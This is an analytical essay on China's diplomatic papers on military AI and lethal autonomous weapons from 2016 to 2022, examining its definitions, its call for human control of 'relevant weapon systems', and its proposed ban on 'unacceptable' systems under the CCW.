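# China's 2021 position paper on military AI and human control of weapons

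## China's position on autonomous weapons before 2021

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the short *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2021, when China submitted it to a UN arms-control conference in Geneva. In it, China asks all states to develop military AI prudently, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control. Readers disagree about how much this means, because the paper neither defines human control nor lists any weapon that China would give up. Two weeks later, the technology site The Next Web dismissed the text as "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). China had already put some of the missing content in writing in papers from 2016 and 2018.

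### The treaty, the expert group and the law of war

The Geneva conference was the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that deals with weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Most of its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and China has accepted all five.

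Parties can add further protocols to the CCW, which made it an obvious place to take up autonomous weapons. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalled that sixteen countries spoke in favour of doing so in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, after a UN human rights expert had warned about the weapons in 2013. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. A single state can also bargain over much smaller matters, such as the length of meetings. The 2019 expert talks lasted seven days instead of ten because Russia insisted on it, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

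The CCW uses the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for, roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a more exact definition, as the UN's disarmament office acknowledges in *What are LAWS?*. Armies have used weapons with some autonomous functions for decades. Mines are the simplest example. Missile defences and sentry guns can detect and engage targets by themselves, and a loitering munition circles over an area until an operator or its own sensors find a target. A broad definition of LAWS would include parts of existing arsenals, while a narrow one might include no existing weapons.

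CCW parties began discussing LAWS in informal meetings in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The group is open to every interested state, as well as to UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. It cannot make law, but its members adopt reports by consensus, and the treaty's parties then decide what to do with them.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires those who plan an attack to direct it only at combatants and military objects (distinction), to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions). Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review the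 legality of each new weapon. China is one of them, as Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). All these duties fall on people and states, "not on machines", in the words of the GGE's later draft text, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. Proportionality is difficult to apply to LAWS because it requires a judgement about a particular attack, and when a weapon chooses its own target, there may be nobody looking at the target when that judgement has to be made.

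### The blinding laser model

China named the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as its model in 2016 and again in a 2022 paper to the CCW GGE on LAWS. CCW parties adopted the protocol in October 1995, before such lasers had come into wide military use. Its first article prohibits states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses. Soldiers who use other lasers must take feasible precautions against blinding people. The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate use of a laser.

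The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can agree to prohibit a weapon before it spreads. But it covers only lasers designed to blind, and it does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling them. A LAWS protocol on the same pattern would still allow states to develop and produce the weapons it covered.

### The 2016 paper

China set out its views at the CCW's previous review conference in December 2016, in the *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*. China wrote that whether LAWS were capable of distinction "remains doubtful", that they were "incapable of proportionate decisions", and that their use would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The doubt about distinction concerned the state of the technology and might one day be removed by better sensors, whereas China stated the objection about proportionality without qualification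 or a time limit. Later in the paper, China also made the first objection more firmly, writing that LAWS "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". It gave no technical argument for either objection.

China also argued that national weapon reviews could not settle the matter, because they vary from state to state and are not legally binding. This is a substantive reply to governments that consider existing international humanitarian law sufficient, since these reviews are a large part of how that law deals with weapons not yet in service.

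China's other main concern in the paper was that LAWS would "lower the threshold and cost of war" and so make wars easier to start and more frequent. China did not explain why, but the argument is familiar in the academic literature. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarise it as the claim that leaders who can send machines no longer have to overcome the objections of their soldiers or, in a democracy, of the public. China also conceded that LAWS would suit very dangerous missions, such as those under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Until states found a solution, it asked them only to "exercise caution" in using LAWS, which is much weaker than a moratorium.

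For the longer term, China supported a legally binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS". This wording covered only the use of such weapons, a limit that became important sixteen months later.

China made all of this conditional on a definition, which it called the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It said states should first settle how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what role humans must have. It wanted strict terms for the human role and would not accept "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'". This criticism applied both to US military policy, which uses the term "human judgement", and to campaigners for a treaty, who introduced "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real judgement over targets and attacks.

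China had a point that "meaningful human control" was vague. Article 36, the British group that did most to promote the phrase, wrote in *Evaluating human control* (2013) that it was using it as a "placeholder" whose contents still needed working out. Five years later, the GGE chair still recorded in the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) that both concepts needed further elaboration. But China did not offer a stricter term in 2016, and in a body that works by consensus, any state that insists on a definition first can delay everything else indefinitely. Some delegations said in 2018 that the lack of a definition should not hold up the talks. Mako's article for the Lieber Institute credits China with consistently demanding meaningful human control, but China usually says only "human control" and rejected the longer phrase.

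### The five characteristics of 2018

In April 2018, China gave its own definition of LAWS in a working paper to the GGE (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7). Under this definition, as quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, LAWS "should include but not be limited to" five basic characteristics.

- Lethality means that the weapon carries enough of a payload, such as an explosive charge, and has the means to kill. A drone that only watches or jams radios falls outside. Some delegations at the April meeting thought lethality essential, while others wanted to re-examine it, given that the underlying issue is the use of force.
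- Autonomy means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing ...". The important words are "entire process". For the International Committee of the Red Cross, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. On China's wording, a weapon that does exactly this would still fall outside if a person controlled some other part of the mission.
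- Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the device once it has started. A working abort command or shutdown switch takes a weapon out of the definition. The Netherlands had used a similar idea in 2017, for attacks that no human can stop after launch. China's wording does not settle the case of a drone that has an abort command which the enemy is jamming.
- Indiscriminate effect means that the device will go on killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It makes no difference who is in front of it. An army that used such a weapon among civilians would already be violating the rule of distinction, with or without a new protocol.
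- Evolution means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". A target-recognition program that engineers train beforehand and then freeze would not qualify. The machine would have to keep changing in the field, in ways its makers did not foresee. What worried delegations about self-learning in April 2018 was that a machine might come to redefine its own targets.

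A definition that requires all five traits at once would cover very few of the weapons that armies own or plan. Within days, Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, made this criticism in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), pointing out that even limited human involvement, or a failsafe for malfunctions, would keep a highly autonomous weapon out of the category. France and Britain also used narrow definitions. In 2016 France had described LAWS as weapons with no human supervision at all, which "do not currently exist", and Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent". Taddeo and Blanchard object to all such definitions because they let a government renounce a weapon that nobody has without addressing the ones that engineers are building.

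Researchers quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE, who said they did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to become real soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If that was their real view, the definition described weapons they expected other countries to build, which is at least consistent with the alarm in the 2016 paper.

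Kania also compared the definition with one from the Chinese military's own dictionary. In 2011, the People's Liberation Army had defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The diplomatic definition covers only weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, so a weapon could meet the military definition and fall well outside the diplomatic one. This is weaker evidence of double-dealing than it appears, because the two texts define different terms and were written seven years apart, and Kania acknowledged that military thinking had moved on since 2011.

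The rest of the 2018 paper was more cautious than the 2016 paper. China repeated its concern for civilians and recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing by weapons that break away from human control. But it wanted no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. As Kania noticed, it also dropped the 2016 sentence supporting a binding protocol. China instead called for full consideration of how general legal norms apply.

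### The statement of 13 April 2018

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the GGE meeting, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate and conclude a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapon systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), an international coalition of non-governmental groups, added China to its list of countries calling for a ban that day. Austria, Colombia and Djibouti also joined the list, which grew from 22 countries to 26. France, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

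The campaign then asked what the ban would cover. The Chinese delegation replied that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to *Report on Activities* (2018) by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator. China's support was therefore narrower than most headlines about it joining the call for a ban suggested.

On the same day, according to Kania, the Chinese air force released details of an upcoming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for swarm combat. She took the two announcements as a sign of "strategic ambiguity", with China keeping its options open while using the language of those who wanted a ban. She suggested that one purpose might be to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to care more about public opinion. She linked this to the Chinese military's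 doctrine of legal warfare, the use of law to constrain an opponent.

The coincidence of dates means little by itself. The parties had set the GGE's timetable the previous November, and nothing in Kania's account indicates that the air force chose its date with Geneva in mind. The contest also didn't contradict the statement, because testing drone swarms is development, which the delegation had expressly left out. China could keep its offer in full and continue development, which fits Kania's reading better than a charge of hypocrisy does.

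Kania thought China was unlikely to release killer robots soon, because the technology was brittle and because Chinese commanders prize centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much latitude. Later research supports both parts of her account. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) also found China backing a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of LAWS. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of official, military and academic writing inside China, identified human control under the Communist Party's leadership and the strategic use of ambiguity as two defining principles of China's approach. This preference for control is a reason to expect Chinese weapons to have off switches and human supervisors, but it concerns obedience to command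 and may do little for civilians.

A ban on use alone leaves a state free to develop, test, produce and possess the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, also bars its parties from developing, making, stockpiling or transferring chemical weapons, and inspectors check compliance. Under a use-only rule, an army could store fully autonomous weapons and train with them, and the ban would first restrict it in wartime, when it would be most tempted to break the rule. Rivals who can see the stockpile have a reason to build their own. Verification would be harder than with lasers or gas, because the difference between a supervised drone and an unsupervised one may be a software setting that is invisible from outside.

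There is still a case for banning only the use of these weapons. Much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a ban on development would be hard to draft and harder to enforce, and the CCW's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions "on the use" of weapons. But China's offer in April 2018 may have been narrower than the blinding laser protocol it took as a model. That protocol also forbids transfers, which the reply Wareham recorded does not mention.

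## The December 2021 position paper, clause by clause

The 2021 position paper covers military AI in general, from research to technology trade. It does not repeat China's April 2018 offer to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, and the words "lethal" and "autonomous" do not appear in it. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted it in Geneva on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the Sixth Review Conference. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Li called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. That is true only of the broad subject, since China had already submitted papers on LAWS in 2016 and 2018. A foreign ministry spokesman said the next day that China wanted to promote the idea of "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). UNODA, the UN's disarmament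 office, lists the text as a working paper, which is one state's contribution to the discussion and does not require the other parties to accept or reject it.

### What the conference decided about LAWS

The GGE's mandate ran out at the end of 2021, so the parties had to decide what came next. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reports that states such as Austria and New Zealand wanted a total ban, while Russia and the United States rejected any binding agreement and preferred a code of conduct. The GGE had reportedly made progress on the outline of a ban that year, but Russia and other opponents kept it from submitting a report. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, writes that closed-door talks then produced a "compromise" text without a mandate to negotiate.

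On 17 December, the parties gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* said this fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, for instance through the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough.

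Klare does not name China among the states that blocked progress, but China's paper was of little use to the states that wanted a treaty. In it, China asks for a "universal international regime" for military AI and for norms "based on broad consensus". It does not ask for a protocol or negotiations, although it had supported a binding protocol in 2016 and this conference was an obvious occasion to do so again.

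### The eight headings

After a preamble on common security, China makes its requests under eight headings.

| Heading | What China asks for | Of whom, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Prudent development and use of military AI; no pursuit of absolute military advantage; prevention of miscalculation and escalation | Countries, "especially major countries", "need to" |
| Military policies | Awareness that military AI "shall never" serve to start a war or pursue hegemony | Countries "need to" |
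| Law and ethics | "AI for good"; respect for national or regional ethical norms; new weapons that comply with IHL; less collateral harm; no misuse | Countries "need to" |
| Technological security | More secure, reliable and manageable AI; human control of relevant weapon systems; efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them; secure data; limits on military use of data | Countries "need to" improve the technology; "must" for control, suspension and data security; "should" for limits on data use |
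| Research and development | Self-restraint in research; "necessary" human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life; human responsibility; trained operators | Countries "need to" |
| Risk management and control | Regulation by tiers and categories; no premature use of dangerous technologies; research on risks; steps against proliferation | Countries "need to"; "should" for research and proliferation |
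| Rules-making | Dialogue with states, companies and social organisations; a universal regime | Countries "need to" |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries; no "overstretching" of national security; fewer barriers to technology | Developed countries "should" help; "we need to" do the rest |

All three uses of "must" appear under technological security. A position paper is not binding, even on the state that wrote it, so the verbs only show emphasis, and some of that emphasis may come from the translation. In the Chinese summary of Li's speech in Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), human control is the last item in a list of things that countries 要 ("should" or "need to") do, with no stronger verb.

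The section on law and ethics departs furthest from China's earlier statements. In 2016, China had called LAWS "incapable of proportionate decisions". The 2021 paper asks countries to ensure that new weapons comply with IHL, which assumes that they can. It also links indiscriminate effects to "misuse and malicious use", which places the fault with the user, whereas in 2018 China had treated indiscriminate killing as a property of the weapon itself. The new wording does not clearly cover a commander who deploys a badly designed weapon in good faith. The paper also refers to "national or regional" ethical norms, which lets each state apply its own. In 2016, China had objected to relying on national weapon reviews because they differ from state to state, and the same objection applies here.

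The heading on military policies adds little, because the UN Charter already prohibits wars of aggression. Megha Pardhi, who studies the Chinese military at the Takshashila Institution in India, compared the clause in Asia Times to a "no first use" policy for nuclear weapons, but the resemblance is loose. No first use bars a country from answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, while China's clause lets a country under attack use whatever military AI it has.

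Several other requests are too general to test. The position paper calls for "tiered and categorized regulation" but names no tiers. China first named tiers in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed banning one class of autonomous weapon. China also wants humans to be the "final subject of responsibility" but does not say whether that means the commander, the operator or the manufacturer. Pardhi doubted that the limit on military use of data could work, because an army can take a model trained on civilian data and use it for its own purposes.

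### Human control of "relevant weapon systems"

The most important sentence, under technological security, is "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control". China adds that states must try to ensure that humans can suspend the systems at any time.

China asks for human control, with no adjective attached, over "relevant" weapon systems that it does not identify. Readers sometimes misread this as a call for "relevant human control", which would be a standard much like the "meaningful human control" that China had rejected as vague in 2016. Chinese statements of the same position make clear that "relevant" describes the weapons, because a modifier of this kind stands directly before its noun in Chinese. A military spokesman quoted in the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) spoke of keeping 有关武器系统 ("relevant weapon systems") always under 人类控制 ("human control").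 China's later submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, has the same word order in 相关武器系统, which also means "relevant weapon systems".

The phrase "relevant weapon systems" occurs three times in the paper and is never explained. Li's speech suggests a broad reading. According to Huanqiu, he said that 人工智能武器, "AI weapons", should always remain under human control, which would cover every weapon that uses AI. A narrower reading, limited to LAWS, fits badly with China's own 2018 definition. If LAWS are weapons that no human controls and nobody can stop, then requiring human control of them amounts to banning them, and a country that wanted a ban would be unlikely to propose it this way.

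The broad reading is therefore more likely. On that reading, the sentence covers more than the 2018 definition does. An AI weapon with no human supervisor and no off switch would break the rule even if it could tell soldiers from civilians and never learned anything new in the field.

How much this would restrict armies depends on what counts as control, and the only concrete element China mentions is suspension. This is weaker than approval of each attack, because a weapon that a person can only suspend will strike unless someone intervenes, even if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off. A weapon that needs approval waits until a person has agreed to a particular strike. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale of such levels from research on how people supervise machines, and used it to ask which of them can keep human control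 of weapons lawful. The campaigners at Article 36 wanted a legal requirement of control "over individual attacks", as Amoroso and Tamburrini put it in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. China's sentence does not mention individual attacks, and even on suspension it requires only "efforts".

Speed makes the difference larger. An operator with two seconds to stop an attack can suspend it but probably doesn't have time to find out whether they should. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a study of the coalitions that formed around "human control", warn that combat may become too fast for human reactions and that people may come to depend on the machine's judgement.

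Chinese military writing from the same weeks suggests how loosely "human control" could be understood. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, summarised an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper predicting that machines would take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans kept planning, final decisions and top-level control. Under that arrangement, a general controls the operation without approving each shot. Another article, on the military's website, called for drones that could act independently if they lost contact with other forces. Nobody can suspend a drone that is out of contact, though its makers could program it to stop by itself. Acting independently might just mean flying home, however, and neither article is official policy.

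Still, a working off switch is worth having. It would let an army stop a malfunctioning swarm after its first mistake, and requiring one would rule out weapons designed to be unstoppable.

### The argument against absolute military advantage

In the section on strategic security, China does not explain how pursuing absolute military advantage leads to miscalculation, mistrust and escalation. Li (2020) had outlined the connection in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, saying that some countries were putting new technologies to military use in pursuit of military advantage, which would disturb the strategic balance and add new risks of conflict.

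A fuller version of the argument appears in Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report from Tsinghua University dated the day after Li submitted the paper. The argument rests on the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes other states feel less safe. Suppose a country uses AI to locate a rival's missile silos and builds cheap, stealthy drones that can hit them. Its leaders may conclude that they no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation, and start to make threats more freely. The rival sees the capability but has to guess the intention, so it prepares for the worst with more missiles, quicker launch procedures and more decisions left to machines. In a crisis, both sides then have less time to check what is happening, and the weaker side has a reason to fire first, before it loses the means to fire. The stronger side is now less safe than before its breakthrough,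 even though neither side wanted a war. Zhu also cites a RAND war game in which the United States and China, with large numbers of unmanned systems deployed in East Asia, lost control of a crisis and ended up in a local war. A war game can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how likely it is.

The argument is convincing for leads that threaten a rival's ability to strike back. It is much less convincing for AI in general, since better logistics software gives an army an advantage without frightening anyone into a first strike. Perhaps "absolute" is meant to mark this difference, but China doesn't define the term or say how to measure it. If absolute advantage means the ability to disarm a nuclear rival, very few programmes come close to it, but if it means being sure to win any conventional war, plenty of armies already have it over their smaller neighbours without any AI.

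The word "seeking" is also a problem because it refers to an intention, and China proposes no inspections, data exchange or body to judge states' intentions. In the next heading, it accepts that countries will go on "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". In a security dilemma, every government describes its own programme this way. The rule therefore permits much of the behaviour that causes the danger, according to the argument above. Some governments would also reject that argument and reply that a decisive lead keeps the peace by deterring attack. China does not answer this objection.

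The request also restricts the leading country more. That country has to hold back now, while one that is catching up can build weapons for years before anyone could accuse it of seeking absolute advantage. Li aimed his appeal for restraint in developing AI weapons especially at "great powers", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. That nominally includes China, but most of the dangerous steps in Zhu's account are American, such as AI upgrades to the B-2 bomber. CNA reported that a researcher at China's National Defense University wanted the military to develop disruptive technologies and change the "rules of the game" of war in China's favour. It is unclear whether that would count as seeking absolute advantage.

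### National security and technology controls

The last heading is largely about trade. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wants countries to "remove man-made barriers" in science and technology. It is criticizing a government that cites security to deny foreign companies access to its technology, investors or market. China does not name that government, but three days later a China Daily editorial, *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), made the same accusations against the United States in nearly the same words.

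A recent example was SenseTime, which CNA describes as China's largest AI company. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 10 December, barring Americans from investing in it, and it had been on a US export blacklist since 2019. The Treasury accused SenseTime of enabling human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so the dispute was not only about military risk. China's complaint predated the sanctions, as Li had condemned "technological decoupling" in his 2020 speech.

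China's position here is hard to reconcile with its request, two headings earlier, for steps against the proliferation of military AI. Export controls are one of the few ways to keep such technology from spreading. In 2020, Li proposed export controls that all countries would join and that would not discriminate among them, aimed at keeping the most dangerous items from terrorists. That is coherent, but it does not help a government worried about another state's army. If that government refuses to sell advanced chips to the army's suppliers, it limits proliferation, as China requests under the sixth heading, but it also puts up the kind of barrier China opposes under the eighth.

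Developing countries have a real interest in access to AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a similar interest, but most of its members renounced nuclear weapons as part of the agreement, whereas China's paper doesn't require any country to give up a weapon.

### What is missing

The paper contains no definition of LAWS, no ban on any weapon, and no mention of AI in nuclear command, where a mistake could do the most damage. Zhu notes that the schemes scholars had already proposed for classifying AI weapons generally prohibited self-evolving machines that attack people on their own and the use of AI in nuclear weapons. Zhu adds that Chinese and American experts had discussed several such schemes at Tsinghua on 4 December, nine days before Li spoke. The paper also has no provisions for verification, so a state that accepted every clause would have no agreed way to check whether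 others were complying.

### First reactions

The official People's Daily called the paper another important effort by China to lead international security governance, according to CCAS's *China Presents Its Position Paper on Application of AI in the Military*. An editorial in China Daily, another official outlet, went beyond the text. It said countries must keep "their weapon systems" under human control, omitting the paper's qualifier "relevant", and that an international mechanism should prevent AI from becoming "a decision-maker for weapons use". The paper does not make the second demand, which would be a serious restriction. The editorial closed by calling the development of military AI "the wrong path", which contradicts China's acceptance of advanced weapons for defence.

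CNA's analysts summarised the paper on 16 December, quoted the sentence on human control correctly and gave no verdict.

Pardhi was sceptical of China's motives. She thought Beijing wanted to look responsible and probably feared it could not catch up with others or lacked confidence in its own abilities. She also suggested that China might be counting on slow negotiations to give its military time to advance. That conflicts with a fear of falling behind, which would make China want rules soon. The paper's appeal to major countries fits the fear, while the absence of any request for negotiations fits a wish for delay. Her better argument is that AI is many technologies, most of them shared with civilian life. The face recognition used at a checkpoint, for example, can also pick out a leader to kill. She concluded that blanket regulation was impossible and that the caveats might make the proposal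 meaningless. This is a fair criticism of the clauses about AI in general, but a weaker one of the clause on human control, which applies to weapons.

Tristan Greene, who wrote the "gibberish" article for The Next Web, complained that the paper did nothing to restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. Greene quoted from the section on law and ethics but did not discuss the sentence on human control in the next section, which is a restriction, though a vague one. Greene was still right on the main point, because a weapon that picks its own targets would arguably comply as long as someone could switch it off. The rest of the paper is not gibberish. Most of its clauses are clear enough to disagree with, though it would be hard to show that anyone had broken most of them.

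NATO had adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, and a Pentagon unit had issued guidelines on responsible AI in November. Zhu suggested that Chinese and American officials go through each other's documents together, including the position paper, and that scholars from both countries write a joint glossary of AI terms, as they had once done for nuclear security. The glossary could usefully have defined the position paper's phrase "relevant weapon systems."

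## The 2022 working paper: which weapons China would ban

Seven months after the position paper, China submitted a working paper on LAWS (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6) for the GGE's session in Geneva from 25 to 29 July 2022. The working paper recommends the 2021 paper to other delegations and reuses much of its vocabulary. It also supplies part of what the 2021 paper left out by proposing that states sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which they would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate.

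### Two classes of weapon

The 2022 working paper describes an unacceptable system in almost the same words China used in 2018, listing the same five characteristics: lethality, autonomy throughout a task, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution beyond human expectations. In 2018 these characteristics defined LAWS, so a weapon that lacked one of them arguably fell outside the GGE's remit. In 2022 they define only the unacceptable class, and China adds that this classification doesn't settle the definition of LAWS. It is an improvement that a drone with an off switch can now count as an autonomous weapon that needs rules.

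For weapons in the unacceptable class, China writes that states "could consider" a legal instrument modelled on the blinding laser protocol. The wording is tentative, but the proposal may be broader than the one China made in April 2018, which was to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons. The new instrument would "prohibit such weapons systems", with no mention of use. China may have meant to include development and production. But the blinding laser protocol covers only use and transfer, so China may instead have worded the proposal loosely.

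Acceptable systems "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China explains, as it had not in 2021, that this means people can use the systems securely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the systems comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. The position paper asked only for "efforts" to make suspension possible, but under the working paper a weapon that nobody can suspend does not count as acceptable.

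The rules for acceptable weapons are much looser. Countries "should decide on their own specific measures" in light of their national situation, and international cooperation would consist of case studies, workshops and exchanges of experience. Russia had taken almost the same position a year earlier. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, quote Russia's view that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control.

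China defends this light regulation by pointing to the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to acting against it. A reconnaissance drone can fly itself without endangering anyone, so a general ban on autonomy would remove harmless functions and, in China's view, weaken legitimate defence. This argument is sound for functions such as flight, but China proposes no special rule for the chain's "decision" step, where software may determine whether a particular vehicle or person is a target. China also asks the GGE to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. These distinctions could be useful, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles threatens far fewer civilians than a drone that looks for people, but China proposes no rules based on them.

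### "Not limited to" five characteristics

China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five it lists. In the next paragraph, it proposes banning systems "with all of the five characteristics". Which systems the ban would cover depends on how one reconciles these statements.

The phrase "not limited to" can be read in two ways. If a weapon must meet every condition on the list to be banned, then each further characteristic would make an already narrow ban narrower. If the phrase instead leaves room for other kinds of unacceptable weapon, such as one that selects people by ethnicity, then the ban is broader and the five traits describe only the clearest cases. Strictly speaking, China's wording allows the broader reading, because China writes that having all five traits is enough for a ban but not that a weapon must have all five to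 be banned.

The narrow reading is still the safer guide to what China would accept. China does not name a sixth trait, or any weapon with fewer than five traits that it would ban. In a body that works by consensus, other states could not add either without China's agreement.

China concedes that the list needs work and encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". The criterion for autonomy could decide whether the ban covers any weapons at all, because China describes autonomous weapons as carrying out missions "assigned by human beings". If assigning the mission counts as human intervention in the task, no weapon with a mission is autonomous in China's sense and the ban covers nothing. If the task begins only after launch, many fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves once fired, already meet the criterion for autonomy.

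It is also doubtful that anyone would build a weapon with all five traits. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how soldiers command robots, calls the 2018 criteria "technologically and logically implausible" in a footnote. The logical problem may be a tension between evolution and indiscriminate killing. A machine that learns from its surroundings normally changes its behaviour to suit them, while an indiscriminate weapon, as China defines it, attacks "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The two traits could coexist, since a device could get better at moving and hiding without learning whom to spare, but it is hard to see why an army would order such a weapon.

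### Three weapons under the five tests

The table applies China's scheme to three hypothetical weapons. In the first two columns, the weapon is a loitering munition that has fixed software and can reliably tell military targets from civilian ones.

| Test | Munition that picks its own targets, but an operator can call it off | The same munition after jamming cuts its link | Self-learning weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop |
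|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No | Arguable: people had control until the link failed | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes, from then on | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| *Always under human control?* | Yes | No | No |
| **Result** | Acceptable, if it complies with IHL | Neither class | Unacceptable: banned |

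The first munition is acceptable even though nobody approves any of its strikes. An operator only has to be able to stop it.

A munition that has lost its radio link is the most important case in practice, because armies routinely jam each other's links. The ban doesn't cover it, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately or evolve. It isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it, so China proposes neither to ban nor to regulate it. If the ban covered every weapon that isn't "acceptable", as the word might imply, it would include any autonomous weapon that loses its link, and China would have had no reason to list five traits.

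Engineers can reduce the problem by programming a munition to land or destroy itself when it loses contact. But an enemy could then defeat it just by jamming it, so its owner has a strong reason to let it keep operating. A common rule about what a weapon must do after losing its link would therefore restrict armies more in practice than a ban on the third weapon. China leaves that decision to each state.

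IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I include attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Using the third weapon would therefore already be unlawful, so a new instrument would add most if it also banned making or storing it.

### How researchers read the scheme

Qiao-Franco and Bode use practice theory, the idea that norms grow out of what people routinely do as well as what governments declare. They argue that competing practices in China's economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy pull its position on LAWS in different directions. If diplomats support a ban while companies and laboratories work towards more autonomy, China's position will look ambiguous even if nobody planned it. Kania instead explains the ambiguity as deliberate. Both explanations can be true, since a government can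 find an unplanned ambiguity convenient and keep it.

Qiao-Franco and Bode also conducted the interviews cited in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, in which Chinese delegates denied that the 2018 definition was narrow. The five traits barely changed in 2022, so the denial applies to the working paper too. The delegates reasoned that weapons without human oversight could soon exist, but this addresses only the human role. Such weapons may well be close, and the disconnected munition in the table is arguably one already. Even if the delegates are right about the technology, the definition is still narrow, because a banned weapon would also have to kill indiscriminately and evolve in ways nobody expected.

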